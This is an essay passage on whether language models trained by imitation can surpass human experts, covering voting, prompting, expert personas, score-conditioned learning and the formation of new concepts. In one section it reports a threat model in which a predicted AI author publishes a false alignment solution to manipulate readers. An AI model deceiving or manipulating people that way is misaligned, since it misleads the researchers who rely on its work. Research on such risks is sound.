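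Other results are less encouraging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models make more similar errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When models failed on a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

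These were votes between finished models, whereas sampling a base model at low temperature amounts to a vote among the people who wrote its training text, but the arithmetic is the same. If the best human experts in a field also tend to make the same mistakes, voting will help least on the hardest questions, where researchers most need it.

In 1980, most doctors believed that stress and stomach acid caused ulcers. A model trained on the medical writing of the time would have learned that answer, and lowering its temperature would have made it give that answer more consistently. Soon afterwards, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that a bacterium was responsible, but few people shared their view. Lowering the temperature works like a majority vote, so it would have filtered out their correct idea just as it filters out rare mistakes.

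### From single answers to long arguments

A chess move is a single choice with a standard notation, while a scientific claim can be worded in many ways. At low temperature, a language model favors the most common next token, which may not lead to the most common conclusion. Suppose 40% of authors begin an explanation with "bacteria", while the other 60% blame a virus but split evenly between three other opening words. The most probable first token is "bacteria", although most authors blame a virus. A program can avoid this by sampling many complete answers and counting their conclusions, but that is harder when each answer is a different ten-page argument.

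If a mathematician gets each step of a proof right 95% of the time, a proof of 50 independent steps has only about an 8% chance of containing no error. A model that avoided the random slips would be far more reliable on long proofs than the mathematician, even if it knew no more mathematics. This could be a large gain for research, where one bad step can ruin months of work.

Learning to avoid an expert's occasional errors is difficult when the learner has only a fixed set of recordings of that expert. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in the worst case, the number of recordings needed to match an error-free version of the expert grows exponentially with the number of steps. Very few recordings of a long task are free of errors to the end, so the learner rarely sees how to continue correctly in the later steps. With a 5% chance of error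 at each step, about one recording in 13 is error-free after 50 steps, but only about one in 28,500 after 200. Zhang and colleagues' proofs avoid this problem by assuming unlimited data.

Sriraman and colleagues show that the learner needs far less data if it can attempt the task itself and ask the expert what they would do at each point. The amount of data needed then grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. In experiments on modular addition and school mathematics, this training clearly beat learning from recordings when the teacher was unreliable. A base model learns from a fixed archive and can't question the people who wrote it. It is probably still better off than the worst case, because authors correct their proofs before publishing them, and a step that is rare in one long argument may be common in shorter ones.

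Zhang and colleagues warn that a model's ability to remove errors is not evidence that it could devise solutions no human expert could. Abreu and colleagues also leave the discovery of new skills out of their framework, so new concepts would have to come from something else.

The gains these methods do offer don't depend on search inside the network. Sampling software outside the network compares the tokens' probabilities and picks the highest, regardless of where that token leads. But the theorems don't rule out internal search, because they assume a perfect copy of the experts without specifying how the network produces it. If the experts plan ahead, copying them might take some planning too, and researchers have looked for such planning in chess networks trained on an engine's evaluations. Once a model matches its experts, though, it needs no further search to beat them by voting.

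## What does a model produce when asked to write as a researcher better than any who exists?

By default, a model produces whatever usually follows such a request in human writing, which is rarely a discovery. Voting among existing authors can't help much, because it suppresses correct ideas that hardly anyone holds. Another approach is to change the simulated author by describing in the prompt a better scientist than any who contributed to the training text. The network then has to predict what that scientist would write.

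### Sutskever's proposal

In a 2023 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Sutskever that next-token prediction might match human performance but not surpass it. Sutskever disagreed. With a smart enough network, he said, you could just ask, "What would a person with great insight, wisdom, and capability do?" Such a person may not exist, but he thought there was a good chance the network could extrapolate how they would behave.

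Patel asked where the network would get this insight. Sutskever answered that it would come from data about ordinary people. To predict their writing well, a network has to learn what produces it, including their thoughts, feelings and ways of doing things. It could then guess what a person would do if they had a combination of characteristics that nobody has had. He expected this to work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

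In Patel's second interview with him, *Ilya Sutskever*, from November 2025, he was more critical of models' ability to generalize, saying that they "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel both expected the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like the first student, only more so. He also said that a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction as much data as a model and knows much less, but understands what they do know more deeply.

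The comparison with the students was about reinforcement learning on competition problems, so it doesn't apply directly to base models. But his complaint about generalization was broader, and the 2023 proposal depends heavily on generalization because no training example shows the person the prompt describes.

### A prompt selects among documents

A base model treats its prompt as evidence about which document it is predicting. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) calls this conditioning. The model predicts how a document with that beginning would continue if it were in the training data. If the prompt is a heading that announces the proof of a famous conjecture, the possible documents include the work of confused amateurs, chapters of novels and April Fools' jokes.

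Here is an invented example. Suppose that a million documents claim to prove the conjecture and 10 of them are correct. A calibrated network, whose probabilities match these frequencies, would continue the heading with a correct proof about once in 100,000 attempts. Now suppose that somebody adds a detail to the prompt, such as a leading journal's acceptance notice, that is 1,000 times commoner in correct proofs than in the other documents. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

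$$\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid\text{detail})}{P(\text{incorrect}\mid\text{detail})}=\frac{P(\text{detail}\mid\text{correct})}{P(\text{detail}\mid\text{incorrect})}\times\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{incorrect})}$$

The table assumes that all the correct proofs have the detail and one in 1,000 of the other documents has it.

| Documents that match the prompt | Correct | Incorrect | Share correct |
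|---|---|---|---|
| Heading only | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| Heading and one detail | 10 | about 1,000 | about 1% |
| Heading and two independent details | 10 | about 1 | about 91% |

The last row is hard to reach because the details in a prompt are rarely independent. A novelist who invents an acceptance notice will probably also invent a prize committee's praise, so adding the praise to the prompt rules out few of the remaining novels. If each sample had a 1% chance of being a correct proof, lowering the temperature would favour wrong proofs, but a user who could check proofs automatically would need only about 100 samples on average.

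Hubinger and colleagues tested this kind of prompt by giving a version of GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", where alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend. The model replied that there was no single solution, which is a reasonable prediction of what a paper with that title would contain. When they added "ARC Technical Report" to the title, after the Alignment Research Center, the model wrote that the report presented a full solution and described what its sections would cover, but still didn't write the solution. This model had been trained further after learning to predict text. The original base model mostly repeated itself at temperature zero, though it also didn't seem to treat the title as a sign of a real solution.

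The model may also respond with fiction or a joke. Hubinger and colleagues point out that "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" could be the title of a serious book or of an April Fools' post. They suggest adding more evidence to the prompt that the book is serious, such as news reports about it and cryptographically signed endorsements. Developers could also train the network on text marked with its true date and web address, so that a prompt could specify a reliable source.

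A prompt could instead date the document decades ahead, when somebody might have made the discovery. When Hubinger and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5, it didn't seem to predict the future. It wrote as a person of the present would, and used "today" to mean the present. They also asked a related model whether newspaper articles were authentic. It often rejected articles dated after 2022, even though it accepted the same articles with earlier dates. A model that treats future dates as a sign of fiction will write science fiction when asked for a research paper from the future.

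Too much evidence in the prompt can also make the described situation so improbable that the most likely explanation is that somebody wrote the text as a prompt for a language model. The network might then write more of the prompt instead of the research.

### A better prompt can't replace ability

The example of the million documents assumes that the network can write a correct proof whenever it is predicting a document that contains one. Without that assumption, the chance of success is roughly a product:

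$$P(\text{correct output})\approx P(\text{document has a correct proof}\mid\text{prompt})\times P(\text{network can complete it})$$

A perfect prompt raises to 1 the probability that the document contains a correct proof. But if the network could complete such a proof only once in a million attempts, the user would still get a correct one only that often. Similarly, a person who reads that a paper won its author a Fields Medal can be almost certain that its proof is right without being able to write the next line.

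A network in this position can still predict the notation, the references and the confident tone. A better prompt may therefore produce a wrong proof that looks more professional and is harder to catch.

The format of the prompt also affects how much the model can compute. Published proofs usually leave out the failed attempts, so a prompt that looks like a mathematician's notebook lets the model write out more of its reasoning than one that looks like a finished paper. But Hubinger and colleagues note that each step of written reasoning is still a prediction of what some author would write, so the prompt has to keep the model predicting a good reasoner throughout.

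Prompts are most useful when the model has an ability that ordinary text doesn't show. On BrainBench, models were better than neuroscientists at telling real results from altered ones, but a model simulating a typical neuroscientist would still write that person's mistaken forecasts. Sutskever's proposal could recover the better forecasts if the prompt made the model simulate someone who forecasts as well as the model can. But Hubinger and colleagues warn that if no present author could plausibly do a task, a model that predicts only present-day text won't do it either, even if it has the ability.

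### Authors inside and beyond the observed range

How far a model has to generalize depends on the author in the prompt. Suppose a network has learned from chess games labelled with the players' ratings, which run from 1000 to 2800. Simulating a player rated 1730 is interpolation, even if nobody in the data has that rating, because the data includes players rated just above and just below. Simulating a player rated 3000 is extrapolation along a measured scale. The network may have learned how moves change as ratings rise, but it has no data on whether those changes continue beyond 2800. Simulating a physicist who thinks in concepts nobody has formed yet is a different problem, because the data includes no author of that kind and extrapolating along a rating scale would not produce the physicist's ideas.

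Sutskever's proposal mixes these cases. Combining one person's characteristic with another's is close to interpolation, and could produce an author with a geneticist's knowledge and a statistician's care. But he also spoke of an imaginary person "with far greater mental ability than the rest of us", which requires at least extrapolation.

There is also no measure of scientists as good as chess ratings, which come from the results of games. A network trained on text about scientists gets data on citations, prizes and famous universities, which partly reflect luck and reputation. If it extrapolates from these, it may simulate someone who is more famous than any living scientist but not better at science.

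Researchers have trained networks to play games and control robots in a way that earns a requested score. This work is better evidence of what happens when a prompt requests a higher score than any in the training data. The chess networks described earlier don't show this, because their designers set the level of play by choosing the training games.

### Requesting a higher score than the data contain

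The method starts with recordings of many attempts at a task. Researchers label each action with the total score the attempt went on to earn, and train a network to predict the action from the situation and the score. They then give the trained network a high score as input and let it act. Versions appeared in 2019, and the best known is the Decision Transformer of 2021, which uses the same type of network as language models. *RvS* (2021) put these methods in a common framework that also covers networks given a goal instead of a score.

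Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out what this training produces with unlimited data. Let $\beta(a\mid s)$ be how often the recorded players took action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $g$ be the requested score. The network then takes action $a$ with probability

$$\pi(a\mid s,g)=\beta(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(g\mid s,a)}{P(g\mid s)}$$

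This is Bayes' rule again, and *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same formula. The formula makes an action more probable if the requested score followed that action more often than it followed the situation in general. An action that no recorded player took keeps a probability of zero. If nobody ever earned the requested score, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined. A real network will still produce an action, but its behaviour depends on how it generalizes from lower scores.

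Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the method finds the best possible strategy if each action has a predictable outcome, the user requests the best achievable score, and that score occurs in the data. Under these conditions, it can far exceed the average player in the data by copying the best recorded attempts.

When luck is involved, asking a network for a high score can make its results worse. In one of their examples, a player chooses between two actions. Suppose the safe action always earns 0.9 points, while the gamble earns 1 point 10% of the time and nothing otherwise. Only the gamble ever earned 1 point, so a network asked for 1 point will always gamble, and will average only 0.1. Similarly, if some research prizewinners made bold guesses that happened to be right, a network asked to write as a prizewinner may learn to guess boldly, and most of its guesses will be wrong.

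Excellent attempts may also be too rare to learn from. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a task with $H$ steps and no randomness where the network needs about $10^{H/2}$ recordings to learn a good strategy, or ten billion for 20 steps. This is because the method learns from the score of a whole attempt. In general, it can't join the good beginning of one attempt to the good ending of another, even with unlimited data. Dynamic programming, a standard method in reinforcement learning, can do this because it estimates the value of each step from what could follow it. It can then find a strategy better than any in the recordings.

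They also tested score-conditioned networks on steering a point towards a goal in the middle of a plane, using recordings of a random walk that tended to drift towards the top right. The networks did well when the score rose gradually as the point approached the goal, though not as well as the best method based on dynamic programming. They did poorly when the point earned a reward only inside the goal, and never learned to earn a positive score when a ring of penalties also surrounded it. Dynamic programming also did better on most of the standard tasks. An exception was a task with only 25 good but imperfect human demonstrations, on which the Decision Transformer beat both plain imitation and dynamic programming.

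These were small networks with narrow tasks, and a large language model has learned much more that might help it extrapolate. Still, the small networks did best where the score measured how close each attempt came to success. Reviews and corrections give some of this information about scientific papers, but a failed proof rarely comes with a measure of how close it came.

### Telling a model that it is an expert

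Recent tests on language models have mostly used expert personas, such as "You are an expert in math". In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 27 tasks, including difficult questions from the benchmarks MMLU-Pro and MATH. Expert personas improved the results or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of persona. The average gains were small, at 0.7 percentage points for each step up in the persona's education and 0.8 for each step towards a narrower specialism.

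The largest Llama and Gemma models tended to score higher with better-educated personas in 51% to 88% of the tasks. But giving the persona a name or a favourite colour, which should have been irrelevant, lowered some scores by almost 30 points. Each detail added to describe an unprecedented scientist more precisely may therefore have effects that have nothing to do with science.

In other tests, expert personas reduced accuracy. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) reports that accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a short expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. In one case, a model correctly calculated the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice, but got it wrong when told it was a mathematics expert. Hu and colleagues suggest that following the persona's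 instructions may interfere with recalling facts.

The same personas improved writing, and they raised scores on open-ended science questions by 0.6 points on a 10-point scale. Hu and colleagues think the science answers improved because their structure suited the AI judge, not because they contained more knowledge. They also tested models trained on the written reasoning of another model, DeepSeek R1. Any persona helped these models with reasoning, coding and science, and it made little difference whether the persona was an expert in the subject.

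The effect on style is even clearer in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested the small model GPT-4o mini on 1,140 open-ended questions. An AI judge scored the answers out of 5. A general expert persona raised the score for depth of expertise from 3.64 to 3.82 and lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.72. Accuracy stayed at 4.05.

These tests show that a claim of expertise doesn't reliably produce better answers, but they don't settle whether Sutskever's proposal would work on a powerful base model. The models tested had already been trained to give good answers, so the word "expert" may have added little. Naming an expert could matter much more for a base model, which might otherwise predict a careless forum post. The tests also used kinds of expert who exist, so they didn't measure what happens when a prompt claims more ability than anyone has.

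### The likeliest author may be another AI

When a prompt calls for superhuman research, the quality of the work is also evidence about who wrote it. Hubinger and colleagues point out that an exceptionally strong chess game in 1990 was most likely played by exceptional people, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a computer. The same will become true of other kinds of work as AI systems improve, and a network that predicts text well will account for the possibility that an AI wrote the research.

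Hubinger and colleagues saw a small sign of this in GPT-3.5. The model's short essay on the future of AI ended with a statement that an AI had written it. When they asked for the author at the start of the text instead, the model gave a human name, Sophia. Further training could have encouraged the model to describe itself as an AI, so this is weak evidence about base models. But Hubinger and colleagues expect the problem to grow as more AI-written text enters the training data.

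Suppose a network assigns a one-in-a-million chance to people producing a certain breakthrough this year, and a one-in-10,000 chance to an unknown AI having produced it. If a prompt presents the breakthrough as real, the network should assign an AI author about 100 times the probability of a human one. Stating in the prompt that a human wrote the paper may not help much, since an AI could have published it under a human name.

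An AI author could make the proposal more powerful, because it gives the network a plausible source for text that no person could write. But the network would then be predicting what that AI would choose to publish. Hubinger and colleagues worry that the AI might be hostile and publish a false solution to the alignment problem to manipulate its readers. This could be dangerous even if the network itself isn't superhuman. They compare the network to a human researcher who tries to do exactly what a hostile superintelligence would do, and nobody should trust that researcher's advice.

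The case that the predicted author would be an AI is stronger than the case that it would be hostile. The chess example supports only the first claim. Much of the AI text in a network's training data may come from ordinary assistants, so the network might simulate a better assistant instead of a hostile superintelligence. The danger depends on what the network has learned about which AI systems could produce such research, and a user can't easily check this from the output.

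Hubinger and colleagues consider several ways to keep the predicted author human. A prompt could describe a world where a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips, but a hostile AI could have faked the evidence of the disaster. Developers could train only on text from before powerful AI existed, though that text leaves out recent science. They could also try to remove all AI-written text from the training data, but a powerful AI might persuade people to write what it wants.

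They also suggest asking for less. A user could try increasingly ambitious prompts and stop when the answers no longer improve, since going further would only make the model more likely to predict text written by an AI. They hope that careful prompts could reach the best work that any conceivable person or group could do. For example, a prompt might show a researcher starting a project, and the model might predict what they would write after a year on it. Such work would be very valuable for science, but it would fall short of what the imaginary person in Sutskever's proposal could do, since that person's abilities would far exceed everyone else's.

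## Can a model with fixed weights form new scientific concepts?

Developers normally stop changing a language model's weights once training ends, whereas a scientist keeps learning during every project. Prompts and voting can draw out knowledge already stored in the weights, but a new field of science needs ideas that nobody had written down when training stopped. Steven Byrnes, an AI-safety researcher, argued in a 2026 essay that imitation can't supply such ideas, because an imitator copies how people use their knowledge but can't copy how they acquire it. His critics reply that a model could learn a good deal by writing notes for itself. The most relevant experiments show models with fixed weights recombining familiar concepts but not inventing new ones, though none of the experiments was a strong test.

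Recombining means arranging known concepts in a new way. Byrnes's example is a pink fuzzy microphone that falls out of a helicopter into a football stadium full of bunnies. Hardly anyone has imagined this, yet every reader understands it at once because all the parts are familiar. Inventing a concept gives people something new to think with. The boundary between the two isn't sharp. For example, a matrix is only a table of numbers with some rules attached, but a student needs weeks of practice before they can use matrices to think about anything else.

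### Why copying a learner is harder than copying an expert

Byrnes describes real learning as an algorithm changing its own weights and becoming more competent the longer it runs. AlphaZero does this across a million games against itself, and he thinks the human brain does it over a lifetime. Some people hope to give language models the same ability with longer context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) or better systems for storing notes. In his view, these address losing track of information, but the real problem is failing to build new knowledge. No set of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of the 35-year-old expert they might become.

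Byrnes asks what would happen if developers trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to imitate another program while that program learned the Atari game Breakout. The program starts with random play and improves over a million steps. The developers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it keep playing. The original program would keep improving for another 10 million moves and might discover strategies it had never used. Byrnes expects the transformer to fail to keep up, because it would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes using only its activations, the temporary values a network calculates while it processes an input.

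Byrnes accepts that imitation could work in principle. An ideal imitator with unlimited computation could consider every possible program, including the Atari program's learning code, and would eventually settle on that code. A real transformer can only learn functions that its layers can compute. Byrnes argues that the only practical way to find out where millions of steps of a learning algorithm lead is to run them, which means running the learning algorithm itself.

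Byrnes applies the same reasoning to a researcher he calls Joe. A language model can imitate Joe as he is today, or as he would be after a month of studying introductory category theory, a branch of mathematics that many people have written about. Byrnes doesn't think it can imitate how Joe would change over years of building a field that is missing from the training data. He makes an exception for very short periods, because people form few new concepts in a minute, and earlier research suggests that activations can imitate a small number of weight updates. He also warns against concluding that language models are stupid or could never lead to superintelligence.

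### A linear algebra textbook for a model that has never met the subject

In the discussion under the essay, Byrnes described an experiment that nobody had run. Developers would remove linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from the training text and train a model on the rest. They would then put linear algebra textbooks in the model's context window and ask it hard questions that the books don't answer directly. He strongly predicted that the model couldn't answer them or develop the subject further.

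His reason is that the concepts depend on one another. A reader who doesn't know what a matrix or a row operation is can't understand a sentence about carrying out a row operation by multiplying by an elementary matrix. After a few weeks of study, the word "matrix" brings the idea to a student's mind immediately, so she can concentrate on eigenvectors, the directions in which a matrix stretches things without turning them. Training can do something similar for a network. If the training text used "matrix" thousands of times, the early layers can turn the word into a useful representation and leave the later layers for harder work. The model in the experiment has had no such training, so it has to work out matrices, then matrix multiplication and then eigenvectors within the layers of one forward pass, and do so again for the next token.

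The number of layers could limit how long a chain of new concepts a network can handle. Suppose, for illustration, that a network needs 10 layers to work out an unfamiliar concept once it has the concepts that one depends on. A network with 100 layers could then handle a chain of 10 new concepts. A chain of 20 would need 200 layers, and adding more textbooks wouldn't help. But if somebody could explain the last concept in words the network already understood, the chain would be short again. Byrnes and his critics disagree mainly about whether such an explanation could exist.

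He supports his prediction with observations of current models. Companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, which makes sense if models use concepts well only after training on them. Some people doing very original work report that models fall back on familiar ideas. Models also struggle more in large private codebases, where many unfamiliar parts interact. These observations also fit the weaker claim that models learn less efficiently from context than from training.

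### How much can a model learn by writing notes?

The main reply in the discussion is that a model doesn't have to understand a subject in one forward pass, because it can use a chain of thought.

Within a pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. Layer 4 at the 72nd token can use what the layers below it computed at the 12th token, but it can't use the result of layer 7 there. A network with $L$ layers therefore gets at most $L$ consecutive steps from its context, whether the context holds one sentence or a thousand textbooks. When the model writes a token, however, the result of the last layer goes back into the first layer of the next pass. If it writes $T$ tokens, then

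$$\text{consecutive steps}\le L\times T$$

A network with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens could take up to a million consecutive steps instead of 100.

Each token carries little information from one pass to the next, though. A choice among 50,000 tokens carries at most $\log_2 50{,}000\approx 15.6$ bits. Even a network as small as GPT-2 has 768 numbers for each token at each layer, or about 12,000 bits at 16 bits each. The early layers of the next pass can't use most of what the last layers worked out unless the model writes it out over many tokens, which later passes then have to interpret.

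The commenter who made this reply thought that a capable model could write explanations it would find easy to use later. Once it found a helpful way to think about matrices, it could write that down and build on it. Byrnes answered that good textbooks already contain such explanations, so the model's notes would just be another textbook. A student can use her own notes because her brain changed while she was writing them. If she sent the notes back to a time before she knew any linear algebra, her earlier self would still need weeks to learn it.

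His answer doesn't rule out that some text could explain eigenvectors to such a network within its layers. Textbook authors write for people, who have different strengths. The commenter suggested that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations suited to itself, make several attempts and notice when one hadn't worked. That might make learning from notes workable, but it wouldn't show that imitation is enough, because the skill would come from outcome-based training. Human writing probably contains few examples of this skill, since people rarely write for a reader who will forget everything except the page.

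The same commenter argued that stored activations can act like updated weights. A transformer keeps the activations from earlier tokens and uses them when processing later ones. The activations at the end of a good explanation might hold a rich, ready-to-use representation of a matrix. Another commenter objected that the activations stored at any layer have passed only through the layers below it. Early layers therefore have access only to simple representations, and the richer ones are available only to later layers, which have less processing left to do. The first commenter agreed with this description but thought models might get around the limit by passing information through written tokens. Stored activations can thus hold a lot of information, but they don't increase the number of consecutive processing steps.

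Another reply is that much research needs few new concepts. The first commenter cited AI research, which can draw on well-developed ideas from statistics, computer science and engineering and still has many easy improvements left to find. Another pointed out that ten years ago one could have argued that no transformer would ever handle eight-hour programming tasks, because those also require some learning. Byrnes replied that a person who had read two billion lines of code could do such tasks by combining things they already knew. This is plausible, but it also supports his critics' argument, because it implies that very broad knowledge can replace some of the learning an ordinary person would need, though nobody knows how much of science a model could do that way.

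*What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay by an AI researcher, agrees that language models are weakest at cumulative learning, where each thing learned makes the next one easier. But it doesn't treat this weakness as a barrier to discovery. A mathematician may learn a new area more efficiently than a model, but the model may still reach new insights there. The essay says models recently appeared to have done this.

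The limit may also come more from transformers than from imitation. One commenter noted that a forward pass can perform only about as many learning steps as it has layers, however the network was trained. Recurrent networks don't have this limit because they carry an internal state from one step to the next. Byrnes accepted that a very large recurrent network could in principle imitate another learning algorithm, but he doubts that training would ever find the right weights. In an informal experiment, a commenter trained a small recurrent network to imitate a standard strategy for choosing among slot machines over 50 rounds, and reported that the network kept learning up to the 100th round. That strategy mostly needs a running tally of wins and attempts, so the result shows an imitator extending a simple kind of learning without forming new concepts.

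### Training a network on records of learning

When a network is trained to imitate only people or programs that are already experts, its training data doesn't show how they improved. *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022) tried to correct this by training on whole learning histories. The researchers first ran a reinforcement-learning algorithm on a number of separate tasks and recorded everything it did, from early failures to later successes. They then trained a transformer to predict each action from the history before it, which covered several attempts at the task. Because the algorithm improved over time, the transformer could predict its actions accurately only by outputting slightly better actions than those in its context.

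After training, the transformer improved at tasks as the record of its own attempts grew, although its weights stayed the same. It also needed less experience to improve than the algorithm it had imitated. This worked in several environments, including some with rare rewards and some with image inputs.

Byrnes doesn't accept that this shows a network learning how to learn. He compares it to watching a friend take an hour and 20 tries to beat the boss in a video game, mostly because the friend has to find the boss's weak point. Someone who watched might beat the boss in five minutes on their second try, but they would have learned about the boss, not how to learn. Similarly, a transformer might use its first few attempts to work out which kind of task it faces and then apply a strategy it saw in training. It would learn faster than its teacher but couldn't discover anything its teacher hadn't.

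He suggested separating the two explanations by cutting off the training histories well before the teacher reached its best performance, then checking whether the student continued past that point. A commenter offered a later experiment of the same type as a counterexample. He later conceded that the graph he had cited didn't show the student surpassing everything its teacher had done, but still thought the results on unfamiliar tasks might count against Byrnes.

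A scientist's notebooks would be the equivalent of a learning history for scientific research. Byrnes doesn't expect these to help either. He thinks a model without linear algebra would fail just as badly if given the notes of Arthur Cayley, who helped invent matrices in the 1800s.

### Models that have read only old text

Researchers can test how a model handles ideas newer than its training data by training it only on old text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a base model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, and a "modern twin" with the same design, trained on text from the web.

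One of their tests comes close to Byrnes's experiment. They gave models trained on old text some short Python programs as examples and asked them to write others, counting a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts worked. These models did far worse than models trained on the web, which contains a lot of code, but they improved slowly as they got larger. All their correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to an example. In the most interesting case, the context contained a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. The model changed a plus sign to a minus sign to produce the decoding function.

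Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. They may be right, but people knew that subtraction undoes addition long before 1931, so the model was applying an old concept in a new notation. The poor results on harder problems don't prove Byrnes right either. The model is small by current standards, it had examples instead of a textbook, and much of its training text came from faulty scans. With the same amount of computation, training on text from conventional scanning software gave only 30% of the performance of training on human-transcribed text, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

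A stronger test would be whether such a model could make a discovery that came after its cutoff date. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. For their own model, Levine and colleagues suggest targets such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines. These would test different abilities. People had written about helicopters long before 1931, so a model could make some progress by combining known parts, while Turing's general definition of computation was much closer to a new concept.

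So far they have tested only how well the model anticipates events. They calculated how improbable nearly 5,000 short event descriptions from the *New York Times* were under the model. Descriptions of events after the cutoff were more surprising, especially for the 1950s and 1960s, after which the effect levelled off. This is a useful measure of how quickly old text loses its value for prediction, but it doesn't test whether the model could invent anything.

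An apparent discovery could also come from modern text that leaked into the training data, for instance through a wrongly dated document or an editor's later footnote. The 1930 model can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany, even though Levine and colleagues tried to filter out such material. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks with questions about 2,344 historical events. Correct answers about events after the cutoff suggest a leak. But the check works only if the model can answer questions about earlier events, because a model that couldn't answer any of the questions would also pass. Leaked scientific ideas are probably harder to detect than leaked events, since a modern explanation of an old theory may not mention a date.

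*InquiTree* (2026) applies a similar idea to current AI agents by comparing their work on research problems from 30 papers, some published before their training data ended and some after. It reports that the agents "falter" on the newer papers, which it takes as evidence that they can't extrapolate reliably. However, a recent paper needn't contain a new concept. The drop could mean that agents struggle even to recombine familiar ideas, or that remembering the older papers inflated their scores on those problems. Some of the training cutoff dates are also estimates.

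### Predicting orbits without finding Newton's law

A network could instead form a new concept during training, while its weights are still changing. The history of astronomy suggests how this might happen. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applied to many other things. The force between two masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at a distance $r$ is

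$$F=\frac{Gm_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where $G$ is a constant. If prediction leads networks to deeper concepts, a network that predicts orbits well might be expected to find something like this law.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with simulated solar systems. They trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets, and it did so accurately even for solar systems it hadn't trained on. They then trained it further on a small dataset of the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. If the network had already organised its predictions around Newton's law, it should have learned the forces easily, but it predicted them poorly. When they searched for the formula that best fitted those predictions, they got a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for each group of solar systems.

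They also developed a more general test, called an inductive bias probe. They repeatedly train a network on small invented datasets in which the right answer depends only on the underlying state, such as the positions, velocities and masses of the planets. They then check whether the network treats similar states similarly on new examples. In the board game Othello, networks tended to group positions by which moves were legal next, even when the boards were different. This is a reasonable shortcut for a network whose only task is to predict the next move.

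*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure with orbits partly to the way the network received the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. At the start of training, the network had no information about which bins were adjacent, and it had only partly learned this after 20 billion tokens. When Liu and colleagues tried to read the coordinates from the network's representations of the tokens, they got an $R^2$ of about 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect fit. A network that represents positions this inaccurately can't calculate distances accurately, so it has little chance of finding a law that depends on $r$.

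Liu and colleagues gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. It now learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. To get representations of Newton's forces, they also had to restrict the network to the most recent positions. A standard approximation shows why this helps. If $\vec r(t)$ is the planet's position relative to the sun and $\Delta t$ is a short time, then

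$$\vec r(t+\Delta t)\approx 2\vec r(t)-\vec r(t-\Delta t)+\vec a(t)\,(\Delta t)^2$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The remaining term contains the planet's acceleration $\vec a$, which comes from gravity. A network that receives only the last two positions needs something equivalent to this acceleration to predict the next one. With a long history, it can instead continue the ellipse.

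This result shows that a transformer trained only to predict can represent Newton's forces. But Liu and colleagues already knew Newton's law and chose a restriction that suited it. Scientists looking for an unknown law wouldn't know which restriction to impose. The prediction task also did little to favor Newton's explanation over Kepler's, because both predict orbits well. Newton's law is more useful when the same idea must also explain tides and falling apples. Human text covers all of these, so training on it favors a common explanation more than training only on orbits does. But modern text also states Newton's law, so researchers can't tell whether a modern language model would have found it independently.

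### Concepts that the data barely support

Some concepts may be out of reach even if a network learns everything it can from the data. The position paper *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) uses Einstein's description of discovery as an intuitive jump from experience to basic principles, followed by logical deduction from them. Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, thinks current AI is good at finding patterns and is rapidly improving at deduction, but has no mechanism for the jump. His main example is general relativity. Einstein had very little data that called for a new theory of gravity, which counts against the view of some researchers that creativity is the compression of data into a simpler form.

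Zahavy's argument challenges the claim that better prediction will eventually produce every kind of scientific idea. It matters less for the claim that imitation could exceed most human researchers, because very few of them have made a jump like Einstein's.

Developers could also update the weights after the model has worked on a problem. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes one method, which is to train a model to make the same predictions without a text as it made with that text in its context. This moves knowledge from the context into the weights, and the model imitates only itself. The essay suggests that combining this training with notes and retrieval might be enough for cumulative learning, though it also considers whether something more fundamental has to change.

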